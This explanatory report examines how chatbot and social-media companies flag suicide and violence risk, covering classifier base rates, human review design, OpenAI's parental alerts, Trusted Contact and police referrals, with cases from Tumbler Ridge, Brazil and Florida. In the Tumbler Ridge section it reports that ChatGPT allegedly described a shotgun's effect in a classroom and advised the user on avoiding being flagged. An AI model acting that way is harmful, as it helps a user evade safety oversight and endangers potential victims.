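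All of this works only if the score is a real probability. In a calibrated model, about 5 percent of the people who receive a score of 5 percent turn out to be at risk. Many models aren't calibrated for the population they monitor. Suppose a developer trains a model on a sample in which half the people are at risk, and it scores somebody at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. On a service with a base rate of 0.15 percent, the same evidence implies a probability of 1.3 percent. A company that treated the 90 percent as the person's actual risk could send police to people who should have received a helpline number.

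### Different responses, different thresholds

The next table puts invented values on three responses. The units are arbitrary, and another person could reasonably choose quite different numbers.

| Response | Harm if false (H) | Benefit if true (B) | Better than nothing above | Better than the milder response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | 0.1 | 10 | 1% | |
| Call to a relative | 5 | 40 | 11% | 14% |
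| Police visit | 60 | 100 | 38% | 48% |

A call to a relative reveals something private, possibly to the person the user fears. A police visit has the largest benefit of these responses, because it may reach someone who cannot answer a phone, but it also has the largest harm.

The last column compares each response with the one above it. A police visit is better than doing nothing once p passes 38 percent, but better than calling a relative only when p passes 48 percent, because the call provides some of the same benefit with much less harm. If there is no relative to call, the police threshold falls. Seyedsalehi and Fazel similarly suggest that a clinician might use a higher threshold for hospital admission when a patient has a lot of social support.

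With these values, an alert from the worked example justifies a message before anyone reviews it. If a reviewer whose errors are independent of the software's confirms the alert, the probability that it is correct is 71 percent, which would justify a police visit. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.1, the probability is 31 percent, which would justify only the call. A company that had never measured the correlation would not know whether a confirmed alert justified a police visit.

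The probability p and the benefit B also have to refer to the same event. The table's B is the average benefit for people who express a plan, most of whom would not have attempted suicide that week. If B counts only preventing a death within the week, p is at most 0.16 percent even after independent review, and B would have to be more than 600 times H to justify the visit. B could be that large, because a life is worth a great deal, but it would also have to reflect the chance that officers arrive in time, find the right address and leave the person safer.

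### How well health records predict suicide

Researchers who use health records can often link them to later hospital visits and death registers, so they have tested prediction much more directly than developers of software that reads messages have.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019), an early review, covered 64 models from 17 cohort studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models scored 0.80 or better on overall measures of classification, but for most of them, no more than 1 percent of the people flagged later died by suicide. The review concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

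A model can rank patients well by suicide risk even when few of those it flags go on to die by suicide. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon et al., 2018) describes a model for American patients seeing mental health specialists. Its area under the curve, or AUC, was 0.86 for suicide deaths. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Visits with scores in the top 5 percent accounted for 48 percent of later suicide deaths. But only 0.26 percent of the patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days, and 5.4 percent attempted it.

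More complex models have helped only slightly. Shortreed and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, compared a simple model with a combination of models that used much more detail about the timing of events. For attempts after mental health visits, the AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.858. Among the top 1 percent of scores, the PPV rose from 10.4 to 11.1 percent.

The largest recent synthesis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), pools 53 studies covering 35 million records. It counts only suicides and self-harm treated in hospital. In the cohort studies, which follow a population forward to see who has the outcome, sensitivity was 45 percent for suicide and 46 percent for self-harm, and specificity was 95 percent for both. So more than half of the people who later died by suicide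 or harmed themselves had been classed as low risk. At the cohort studies' yearly base rates of 0.7 percent for suicide and 2.1 percent for self-harm, the PPV was 6 percent and 17 percent.

Case-control studies appeared more accurate, with a sensitivity of 82 percent for self-harm. These studies compare people who have had the outcome with a chosen group who haven't, and Spittal and colleagues warn that this design exaggerates accuracy. It also lets the researcher set the base rate. In a Turkish study in the review, 45 percent of the 218 participants had attempted suicide, and 84 percent of the model's positive results were correct. If the base rate were 2.1 percent and the sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, only about 12 percent of positive results would be correct.

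The review also calculates how a given LR+ would perform in populations with different base rates. The pooled values were between 6.5 and 9.9, so the column for an LR+ of 10 slightly overstates how well current models perform, and the column for 50 greatly overstates it.

| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV at LR+ 10 | PPV at LR+ 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
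| Suicide after psychiatric discharge | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13.2% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after psychiatric discharge | 6.5% | 41.0% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

The figures at the bottom, which look usable, cover a whole year. Clinicians deciding what to do after a discharge usually care about the next few days or weeks, when fewer people will have had time to harm themselves. After psychiatric discharge, the base rate for self-harm is 6.5 percent over a year and 2.1 percent over four weeks. At the four-week rate, even a model with an LR+ of 20 would have a PPV of only 30 percent.

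Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than earlier questionnaires. However, they judged only 3 of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, and had to leave out 48 others that reported too little data. Their results do show that even a detailed medical history is a poor guide to who will act. But they don't measure how well a classifier recognises a plan that someone has just typed, because the review excluded models that predicted only suicidal thoughts.

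### Whether a low predictive value rules out acting

*Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) sets out and replies to the two objections that critics of suicide prediction usually make. The first is that low positive predictive value (PPV) exposes many patients who would never have died by suicide to intrusion or coercion. The second is that low sensitivity means most suicides happen among patients classed as low risk, and clinicians may be falsely reassured by the label. Saltz and Leibowicz found a related debate among mental health professionals about whether to assign risk levels at all, since a person labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never expressed.

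Kessler and colleagues respond by asking whether clinicians' evaluations are any more accurate. The question is fair, because clinicians would still have to make the decision without the software. But the Kessler team's model for US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals had a PPV of only 1.2 percent for suicide within a year, according to Spittal and colleagues' review. The critical review *Suicide prediction models* (2019) also considers the critics' case and calls existing tools "suboptimal".

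The stronger reply is that 1 percent may be enough. Ross and colleagues, who include Kessler, modelled a programme that identifies high-risk adults in American primary care and offers them one of two interventions. One was a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year and was assumed to cut suicide attempts by 17 percent. The other was cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, which cost $1,088 a year and was assumed to cut attempts by 53 percent. They counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the person's health.

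The calls needed a PPV of at least 0.8 percent for attempts or 0.07 percent for deaths, and therapy needed at least 1.7 percent for attempts or 0.2 percent for deaths. Several existing models exceeded both thresholds for attempts, with PPVs of 2 to 6 percent. Ross and colleagues point out that doctors already prescribe on similar odds. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes somewhere between 0.6 and 2 percent.

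Under the formula, a threshold of 0.8 percent means that helping one person who would have attempted suicide is worth about 125 times the cost of a needless intervention. That ratio depends partly on how well the interventions work, and the evidence for this came mostly from people who had sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Patients identified by software at a routine appointment may respond less well. If the calls were half as effective, the required PPV for attempts would double to 1.6 percent. With a stricter limit of $50,000 per QALY, a model with 95 percent specificity would need a sensitivity of 57 percent to justify the calls, instead of 17 percent.

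In this model, the only consequences of a false alarm are the money spent and the patient's time, a little over two hours for the calls and about 24 hours for therapy. Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma because they had no data on them from primary care.

Their published results give a rough estimate of how much harm would cancel out the programme's benefit. With a sensitivity of 25 percent, the calls gained an average of 0.0016 QALYs per person over a lifetime. The evaluation costs imply just under one alert per person over the same period, with future years discounted in both figures. The gain is therefore about 0.0017 QALYs, or 15 hours of healthy life, per alert. If fear, shame or lost trust took more than that from the average flagged patient, the calls would do more harm than good, even ignoring their financial cost. For therapy the equivalent figure is about 42 hours.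 A doctor's question and a few friendly phone calls could well do less than 15 hours' worth of harm. A police visit that ended in a night in hospital against the person's will might do more, and it would also need its own evidence of benefit.

Spittal and colleagues answer the economic argument differently. When sensitivity is below 50 percent, most of the people who could benefit score below the threshold and get nothing. They would instead give every patient treated for self-harm a needs assessment and offer effective aftercare. Ross and colleagues reach a different conclusion, but their figures support this proposal for these patients. About 2 percent die by suicide within a year, ten times the PPV for deaths that Ross and colleagues require even for therapy. Every one of these patients is therefore above the threshold before any software scores them, so using a model would only take help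 away from some.

In ordinary primary care, where the yearly rate of attempts is below 0.2 percent, the average patient's risk is below the threshold, and a model might find the patients above it. A chat service with hundreds of millions of users is in a similar position because it can show everyone a helpline number but cannot have a trained person call them all. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that a low PPV may also be acceptable where attempts are this rare, if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. Fazel helped to develop OxSATS, one of the tools they defend. They acknowledge that the final test is a trial of whether using a model improves patients' outcomes, and in 2024 they knew of no such trial for any suicide prediction model.

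## How human review is organised

The reviewer in the worked example kept 90 percent of the true alerts and rejected 95 percent of the false ones. A real reviewer's accuracy depends partly on the employer's procedure, which determines who opens an alert, what training they have, how much they can read, how long they may take, which written criteria they apply and what they can do next.

A reviewer who sees only the message "I can't do this any more, tonight is the end of it" may well send for help. A reviewer who can also read the earlier messages might find that the writer is giving up on a dissertation, or that an hour earlier she described saying goodbye to her sister.

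OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff review conversations that suggest violence against others. They read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and consider any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the alert, ban the account or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI keeps the criteria for referral flexible because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT.

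The company has published less about its criteria for self-harm. Its announcements and help pages refer to "acute distress", "a serious self-harm concern" and "a serious safety concern" without defining them. Reviewers may have more precise instructions, but outsiders can't tell whether a particular decision followed them.

### Facebook's programme

Facebook built an early and very large system in which software found worrying posts and people decided what to do about them. It began testing in the United States in March 2017 and announced in November that it would expand to most of the world, though not to the European Union. As Facebook described it at the time, the process had four steps:

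1. A classifier scored posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts. It also used the comments, because a friend who writes "Are you ok?" may have noticed something.
2. Posts above a threshold went to the company's content reviewers, with the most urgent-looking ones first.
3. A reviewer could dismiss the alert, or have Facebook show the person helpline numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend.
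4. If the danger seemed imminent, the case went to a smaller team with special training, which could ask the police or another emergency service to make a welfare check.

Facebook reported that alerts from its software led to more than 100 welfare checks in one month of 2017. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in twelve months, or nearly ten a day. Neither figure shows how many of those people were in danger or how many alerts the reviewers dismissed.

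The person who wrote the post had no part in the decision. They might not learn that a stranger had read it until the helpline numbers appeared or an officer came to their door.

Meta, formerly Facebook, still passes cases to the police, as it did in Meerut in 2026. The rest of the description is eight or nine years old, and Meta may have changed the classifier, the thresholds and the reviewers' instructions since then.

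### Parental alerts in ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts for parents who have linked their account with their teenager's. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the case and decides whether to contact the parent. At the launch, OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and said it would rather alert a parent than stay silent, which amounts to choosing a low threshold for alerts.

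According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company may now also alert parents to signs of disordered eating, or to an account it has deactivated over violence. It promises that trained staff will review the self-harm and eating alerts, but says the process for deactivations may differ. An alert briefly describes the type of concern but includes none of the conversation, and parents cannot get a transcript on request. The guide advises parents to talk to their child, and to call emergency services if they think the child is in immediate danger. It does not mention OpenAI warning the teenager before contacting the parent.

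Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* quotes Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, as saying that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent hears about it, and that the company aims to notify the parent within an hour of the teenager's message.

The alerts did badly in an outside test. In *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no alert reached the parent accounts. Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that these sessions lasted up to an hour and that four alerts arrived during broader testing, all from accounts with longer conversation histories.

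OpenAI told the institute that alerts become available only three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute replied that only some of its accounts had been inside that window. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the Los Angeles Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active. Engadget reports that the company also thought a technical issue might have delayed messages.

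If even a few of the accounts were fully active, something failed, but an outside test can't show whether the classifier missed the conversations, a reviewer dismissed them, or the messages never went out. OpenAI could find out from its own logs. The three-hour wait is itself a weakness, since a parent may link the accounts because they are worried about that evening.

### Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched for adults in May 2026, gives the user more control. OpenAI and its later help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe these steps:

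1. The user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If software detects talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, the user sees a message that OpenAI may notify the contact. The message encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
3. Trained staff review the conversation, with a target of under one hour.
4. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It gives the general reason, with no quotation or transcript, and links to advice on how to help.

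OpenAI promises that a conversation will go to reviewers only if the user has seen the warning. A user whose joke triggers the software therefore learns of the false alarm even if the reviewer dismisses it and the contact is never notified. The warning also gives a user in real danger time to call the contact themselves, but also time to close the app or remove the contact, which OpenAI allows at any time. OpenAI doesn't say in its guides whether removing the contact during the review stops the notice.

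The contact has to make a harder decision than the reviewer while knowing less about the conversation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask directly about suicide and, if they can't reach the person, to try another route or another trusted person. It tells them to call emergency services if they believe the danger is immediate. A contact whose calls go unanswered at midnight must decide whether to send the police based on a notice that suicide "came up". The contact may know things the reviewer might not, such as that the user is asleep by ten or has attempted suicide before, but can't find out whether the user mentioned a plan.

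The feature also protects only people who have set it up. NPR (2026) reported that a producer saw no mention of it when she opened a new account. When she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI described its adoption only as "good".

Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. All of them belonged to peer support groups, so they were used to talking about suicide. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who have told nobody, because seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden. She wanted research on the feature's effects before accepting that it saved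 lives.

### Calling the police about self-harm

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and it made no exception for teenagers. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested one. According to Fox News, he said it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when young people talk seriously about suicide and the company can't reach their parents. He estimated that about 1,500 suicidal people might use ChatGPT each week, which is a tenth of the 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week. Reviewers would have to find these people among the far larger number of users who discuss suicide with ChatGPT.

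*ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects "imminent harm" from user* quotes a written version of the plan, which limited calls to police to cases of imminent harm. OpenAI was still working on the process when it launched parental alerts at the end of the month, despite the "now" in that headline.

In their May 2026 primer, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no chatbot company that sent self-harm cases to the police. This adds little evidence about OpenAI, because their source for that company is the same statement from August 2025. The finding also applies only to chatbots, so it does not cover Meta's social networks.

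OpenAI's 2026 documents suggest that its policy for adults has not changed. They mention law enforcement only when discussing harm to others, and the guides for parents and trusted contacts leave it to those people to call emergency services. In October the company said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown. The announcement was about violence, so most or all of the referrals probably concerned threats to others, but some could have involved self-harm. Neither the April statement nor the current guide for parents confirms that OpenAI acts on its 2025 plan for teenagers whose parents can't be reached.

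### One reader or two

A second reader can reduce false alarms or missed cases, depending on the rule for combining the two decisions. The table starts from the 1,350 true alerts and 9,985 false alarms in the worked example. Its figures hold if each reader spends five minutes on an alert, keeps 90 percent of the true alerts and rejects 95 percent of the false ones, and if the readers' errors are independent.

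| Rule | True alerts passed | False alarms passed | Share true | Reading hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 945 |
| Both must pass the alert | 1,094 | 25 | 98% | 1,087 |
| Either can pass the alert | 1,337 | 974 | 58% | 1,746 |

Requiring both readers to agree adds only 142 hours of work, because the second reads only the alerts that the first has passed. It removes nearly all the remaining false alarms but also misses another 121 real cases. That trade-off could be reasonable if an alert leads to a police visit, but poor if it leads to a friendly message. Letting either reader pass an alert takes far longer, because the second must read everything the first rejected.

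In practice, a second reader will help less than this. Two colleagues with the same training and the same view of the conversation will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second may agree with the first's verdict because they can see it. Hiding that verdict takes little effort and would help with the second problem.

### Speed and care

An hourly target is hard to meet because alerts arrive unevenly. Suppose a night team can read 12 alerts an hour and usually receives 10. If 18 an hour arrive for three hours, 18 alerts will be waiting at the end, and the last will wait an hour and a half. When arrivals return to 10 an hour, the team will need nine more hours to clear the queue.

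The team could avoid the backlog by spending three minutes on each alert instead of five, but reviewers would probably read fewer of the earlier messages. It could also read the highest-scoring alerts first, which helps the people who express themselves most explicitly but makes others wait longer. Hiring extra night staff would avoid both problems, though they would have little to do on most nights.

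OpenAI's two targets may cover different periods. The hour Jonas described runs from the teenager's message to the moment the notice reaches the parent. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI says it tries to review notifications in under an hour but doesn't say when that hour starts. OpenAI gives no figure for how often it meets either target, and an average would hide the long waits after a surge.

An hour may be soon enough for a friend to check in, but it is far too long for someone who has already taken an overdose. OpenAI therefore states that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

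### Clinicians and content moderators

Content moderators usually decide whether a post breaks a rule. Moderators who review crisis alerts need different training because they have to judge whether someone is in danger, and a person can be in great danger without breaking any rule. OpenAI says its self-harm reviewers are specially trained but does not say they are clinicians.

Clinicians know more about suicide and, as Saltz and Leibowicz note, accept a duty of care and enforceable rules about when to act. But much of their skill lies in asking questions, which they can't do if they can only read a transcript. Clinicians are also scarce, and spending fifteen minutes on each of the 11,335 alerts in the example would take them about 2,830 hours a week for every million users.

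A service could instead have moderators read everything and pass the hardest tenth to clinicians, who would then need about 283 hours. OpenAI uses outside expertise in roughly this way for difficult cases of possible violence. However, a moderator may confidently dismiss a serious case, and then no clinician sees it.

### Asking the person first

Trusted Contact tells the user that a notice may be sent, but its published steps don't include a reviewer asking the user anything. Asking could settle many cases. A crisis line counsellor can ask whether someone has a plan and whether they are alone. If reviewers asked too, a user who was quoting a song could say so, and a teenager who is afraid of a parent could explain that before the parent receives an alert.

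Asking the person directly takes time, and some people will deny being at risk because they fear a police visit or an involuntary hold. Others will not answer, so the service needs a written rule for how long the reviewer should wait and whether silence is a reason for more concern. Silence can mean that the person has fallen asleep or lost consciousness, and without a rule the response may depend on the judgement of whichever reviewer is on duty.

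### Checking cases that the software did not flag

Reviewers who read only alerts can find false alarms but not the cases the software missed. Somebody has to read a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many were missed.

Randomly sampling the people the software did not flag is an inefficient way to find missed cases. In the worked example, the software missed 150 of the 988,665 people it did not flag, so a sample of 10,000 would contain one or two of them. The low threshold in the earlier table would have produced 40,045 more alerts, including 105 of the 150. A sample of 10,000 from this group, which scored just below the threshold in use, would contain about 26 missed cases and take around 830 hours to read. It would include none of the other 45, whose messages scored lower.

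The larger problem is privacy, since staff would read intimate conversations that had not been flagged as dangerous. Under Trusted Contact, such a check would break OpenAI's promise that a conversation goes to human review only after the user has seen a warning. The company could ask for volunteers, or run invented conversations through the live system and follow each one to see where it stopped. Invented conversations would protect users' privacy but may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

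### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A correct review only helps if the people who act next follow it. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection camera system raised an alert about a 16-year-old pupil holding an empty crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school district's security department reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it.

The principal had also received the alert and reportedly did not realise that the department had cancelled it. She told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the pupil and searched him.

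Omnilert, the vendor, said afterwards that its system had worked as intended. The design relies on a person to check what the system flags, and the security staff did reach the right answer. But they could only cancel the alert on the system, not stop the principal from reporting it or recall the officers.

A safer design would send the alert only to the reviewers until they had decided. But when a gun may be present, a school might reasonably refuse to wait and send the alert to several people at once. A cancellation would then have to reach all of them, including any police already on the way, and somebody would have to confirm that each had received it. The principal and the school's officer would also need a rule requiring them to check the alert's current status before passing it on.

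## How AI companies decide whether to call the police

In June 2025, some OpenAI staff who read a user's conversations wanted to alert the police, but the company decided not to, according to press reports. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada, and then shot herself. The dead included five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

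### The Tumbler Ridge decision

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI closed the account for a policy violation but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

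When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for spotting banned users who come back had missed her. OpenAI then shared the second account with the police.

Accounts of the disagreement among staff come from the press and from lawsuits. Financial Express, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that Van Rootselaar had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees examined the messages. Some thought the threat might be real and wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for doing so, and the company's leaders decided against it. Victims' families and other plaintiffs allege that two of the employees found the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió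 a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Credible and imminent are separate conditions, because someone may seem quite likely to hurt people one day without giving any sign of doing so soon. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it in June would have struggled to call it imminent.

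Financial Express reports that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health and had once temporarily removed firearms from it. OpenAI's reviewers would not normally have known this, and the police did not know about the flagged conversations.

It is still unclear how much the reviewers could have learned from the chats. In a court filing in November 2026, OpenAI's lawyers said that she sent more than 10,000 messages, none of which mentioned the school, and that her average use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November. These figures cover months after the June ban, so they must include the second account. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones magazine articles, which reported that ChatGPT had described the effect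 of a shotgun in a classroom and advised her on how to avoid being flagged. If those exchanges took place after the ban, the reviewers could not have seen them.

OpenAI has asked the court to keep the full account history sealed, arguing that its release could harm the police investigation. It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over records. The judge is due to hear a request to open the court records on 17 December.

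### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now says it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. O'Leary attributed this to the more flexible criteria described earlier, which do not require a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack. The company had refined the criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement.

If a person planning an attack had a 50 percent chance of mentioning each of the three details to a chatbot, independently of the others, a rule that required all three would catch only one attacker in eight. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its old criteria, so its earlier rule may have been looser. A flexible rule can catch more of these people, but it also gives reviewers more room to disagree and makes it harder for anyone outside the company to check whether they applied it consistently.

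The wording of the standard has changed little. In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI still promised to notify law enforcement when there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". However, the evidence that reviewers may accept for such a risk has changed.

According to the post, the software that picks out accounts includes classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms. After the first human review, only a limited number of cases reach the deeper investigation that can end in a call to the police. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police and does not promise to tell users that they have been referred.

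Banning someone without telling the police can make matters worse in one respect, because the company can no longer monitor an account that had worried its staff, and nobody else starts watching. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after being banned, and OpenAI didn't notice. After the attack, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users, review its automated thresholds periodically and set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.

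OpenAI has since added some steps short of a ban. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. A pause might give a user less reason than a ban to open a new account, though OpenAI has published no evidence on this.

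According to O'Leary, the changes to the criteria were several months old by late February, so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen them before the attack. She did not say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts that staff had banned under the old criteria. Her assurance about what the company would do today is also hard to test, because anyone who rereads the attacker's messages already knows about the attack.

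### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

Mint, citing another Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year. In the summer of 2025, staff from the investigations, operations, product policy and legal teams met to review about ten cases and settle the criteria for referral. The investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team argued for more privacy, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly also done internally.

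In one case, OpenAI had contacted the police about a Tennessee pupil whose chats looked like preparation for a school shooting. The staff also discussed a Texas teenager who spent hours role-playing an attack on his own school. He had uploaded a map of the school, photographs of pupils he wanted to imagine killing, and pictures of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees who spoke to the Journal knew of no violence by him since.

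OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. It now makes as many referrals in one or two weeks as it reportedly used to make in a year. The earlier range comes from unnamed sources and the later count from the company, and the two may not cover the same kinds of case. Looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, but better detection and more users could also have contributed.

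The new total of 15 referrals a week is still only one for every 60 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users.

Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from. It also did not report how many flagged cases its staff had reviewed or how many referrals turned out to be false alarms.

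The number of cases reviewed would show how selective the staff are. They would have referred one in ten if they had read 2,000 cases in the quarter, but one in a thousand if they had read 200,000. Neither proportion would show whether they had referred the right cases. To find that out, OpenAI would need to learn what the police found and what happened to the people whom the staff considered referring but didn't.

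OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests to the company, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Agencies initiated these requests, so the figures do not show how often OpenAI approaches the police.

OpenAI has promised to publish the first of its twice-yearly safety reports in early 2027. It will cover July to December 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that the company has not listed the metrics it will publish or committed to breaking down referrals by country.

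In its October announcement, OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It supported this with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and one about a farmer in Brazil.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

The farmer, a 36-year-old in the state of Espírito Santo, had talked to ChatGPT for about two months. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026), a BBC News Brasil article in Correio Braziliense, describes his messages. He wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and that the person had refused because the boy was a child. He also asked about poisons and wrote of buying a gun and shooting at the police so that they would kill him. OpenAI refers threats against others to the police, but not self-harm, and the two were hard to separate in this man's messages.

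OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. The justice ministry's cybercrime laboratory passed the case to the state police on 16 June 2026. Officers arrested him on 19 June and said he had planned to act the next day.

A week after the arrest, a senior officer said the files had let the police prevent a serious crime that was about to happen, according to Gazeta's *Conversa com IA ajuda polícia a prender pai*. Forensic staff had not yet examined what the police had seized. Officers had found four bottles of an unknown substance and a tied rope, which they took as a sign that the man was suicidal. He had told ChatGPT that he also had a gun, but the accounts of the search don't mention one.

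The man denied meaning to kill his son, and his lawyer said he had only been talking nonsense to a chatbot. On 13 August, after 54 days, a court released him because the police were taking too long to finish investigating. It made him wear an electronic tag and barred him from contacting the boy or the boy's mother. Prensa Libre's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, a BBC article from September, reported that prosecutors had still not charged him and that the police were examining his phone for evidence that he had contacted a hired killer.

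The court ruled on the delay and did not decide whether he was dangerous. If the phone shows that he approached a killer, the referral may have saved a child's life. If it doesn't, he may have invented the offer, or meant what he wrote but not yet acted on it. The arrest removed the most direct way to find out, because he was in custody on the day of the supposed attack.

OpenAI also made the man's messages harder to interpret by sending them to the police without ChatGPT's replies, and it did not tell the BBC why. Investigators in Brazil thus had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who can read both sides. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer and law professor, argued that the police need the whole conversation because what looks like a plan may turn out to be a fantasy or an outburst in context. The replies would also show whether the chatbot had encouraged the man.

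### Anthropic and the diary entry

Anthropic also refers users to the police. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told its chatbot Claude that she was going to "shoot up" the sheriff's office, apparently right away. According to Asianet Newsable's *'I'm Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff's'*, another message from the account, sent at about 1 a.m. the next day, mentioned a new gun and said she was "done".

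Anthropic's software flagged the conversation. According to Business Today, a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident, and she now faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a kind of diary, and RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem* reports that she denied intending an attack. The court set her arraignment for 2 November.

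On paper, the case for calling the police about her is stronger than the case for calling them about Van Rootselaar. She named a target, mentioned a weapon and seemed to give a time, whereas OpenAI says Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school. A reviewer with only the text would have to take the Florida messages seriously. But people also write furious things in diaries, and a reviewer cannot tell from the words whether the writer has bought a gun.

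The Florida law makes it a crime to send or post a written threat to kill or injure someone, or to carry out a mass shooting, in a way that lets another person see it. It is debatable whether a private chat with software meets that description. If it does, the reason may be that Anthropic's staff can read the chats, in which case the monitoring would have helped make private writing a crime. Arrest counts would also be a poor measure of whether referrals are correct, because under a law like this police can arrest someone for the message itself, whether or not that person ever planned to act.

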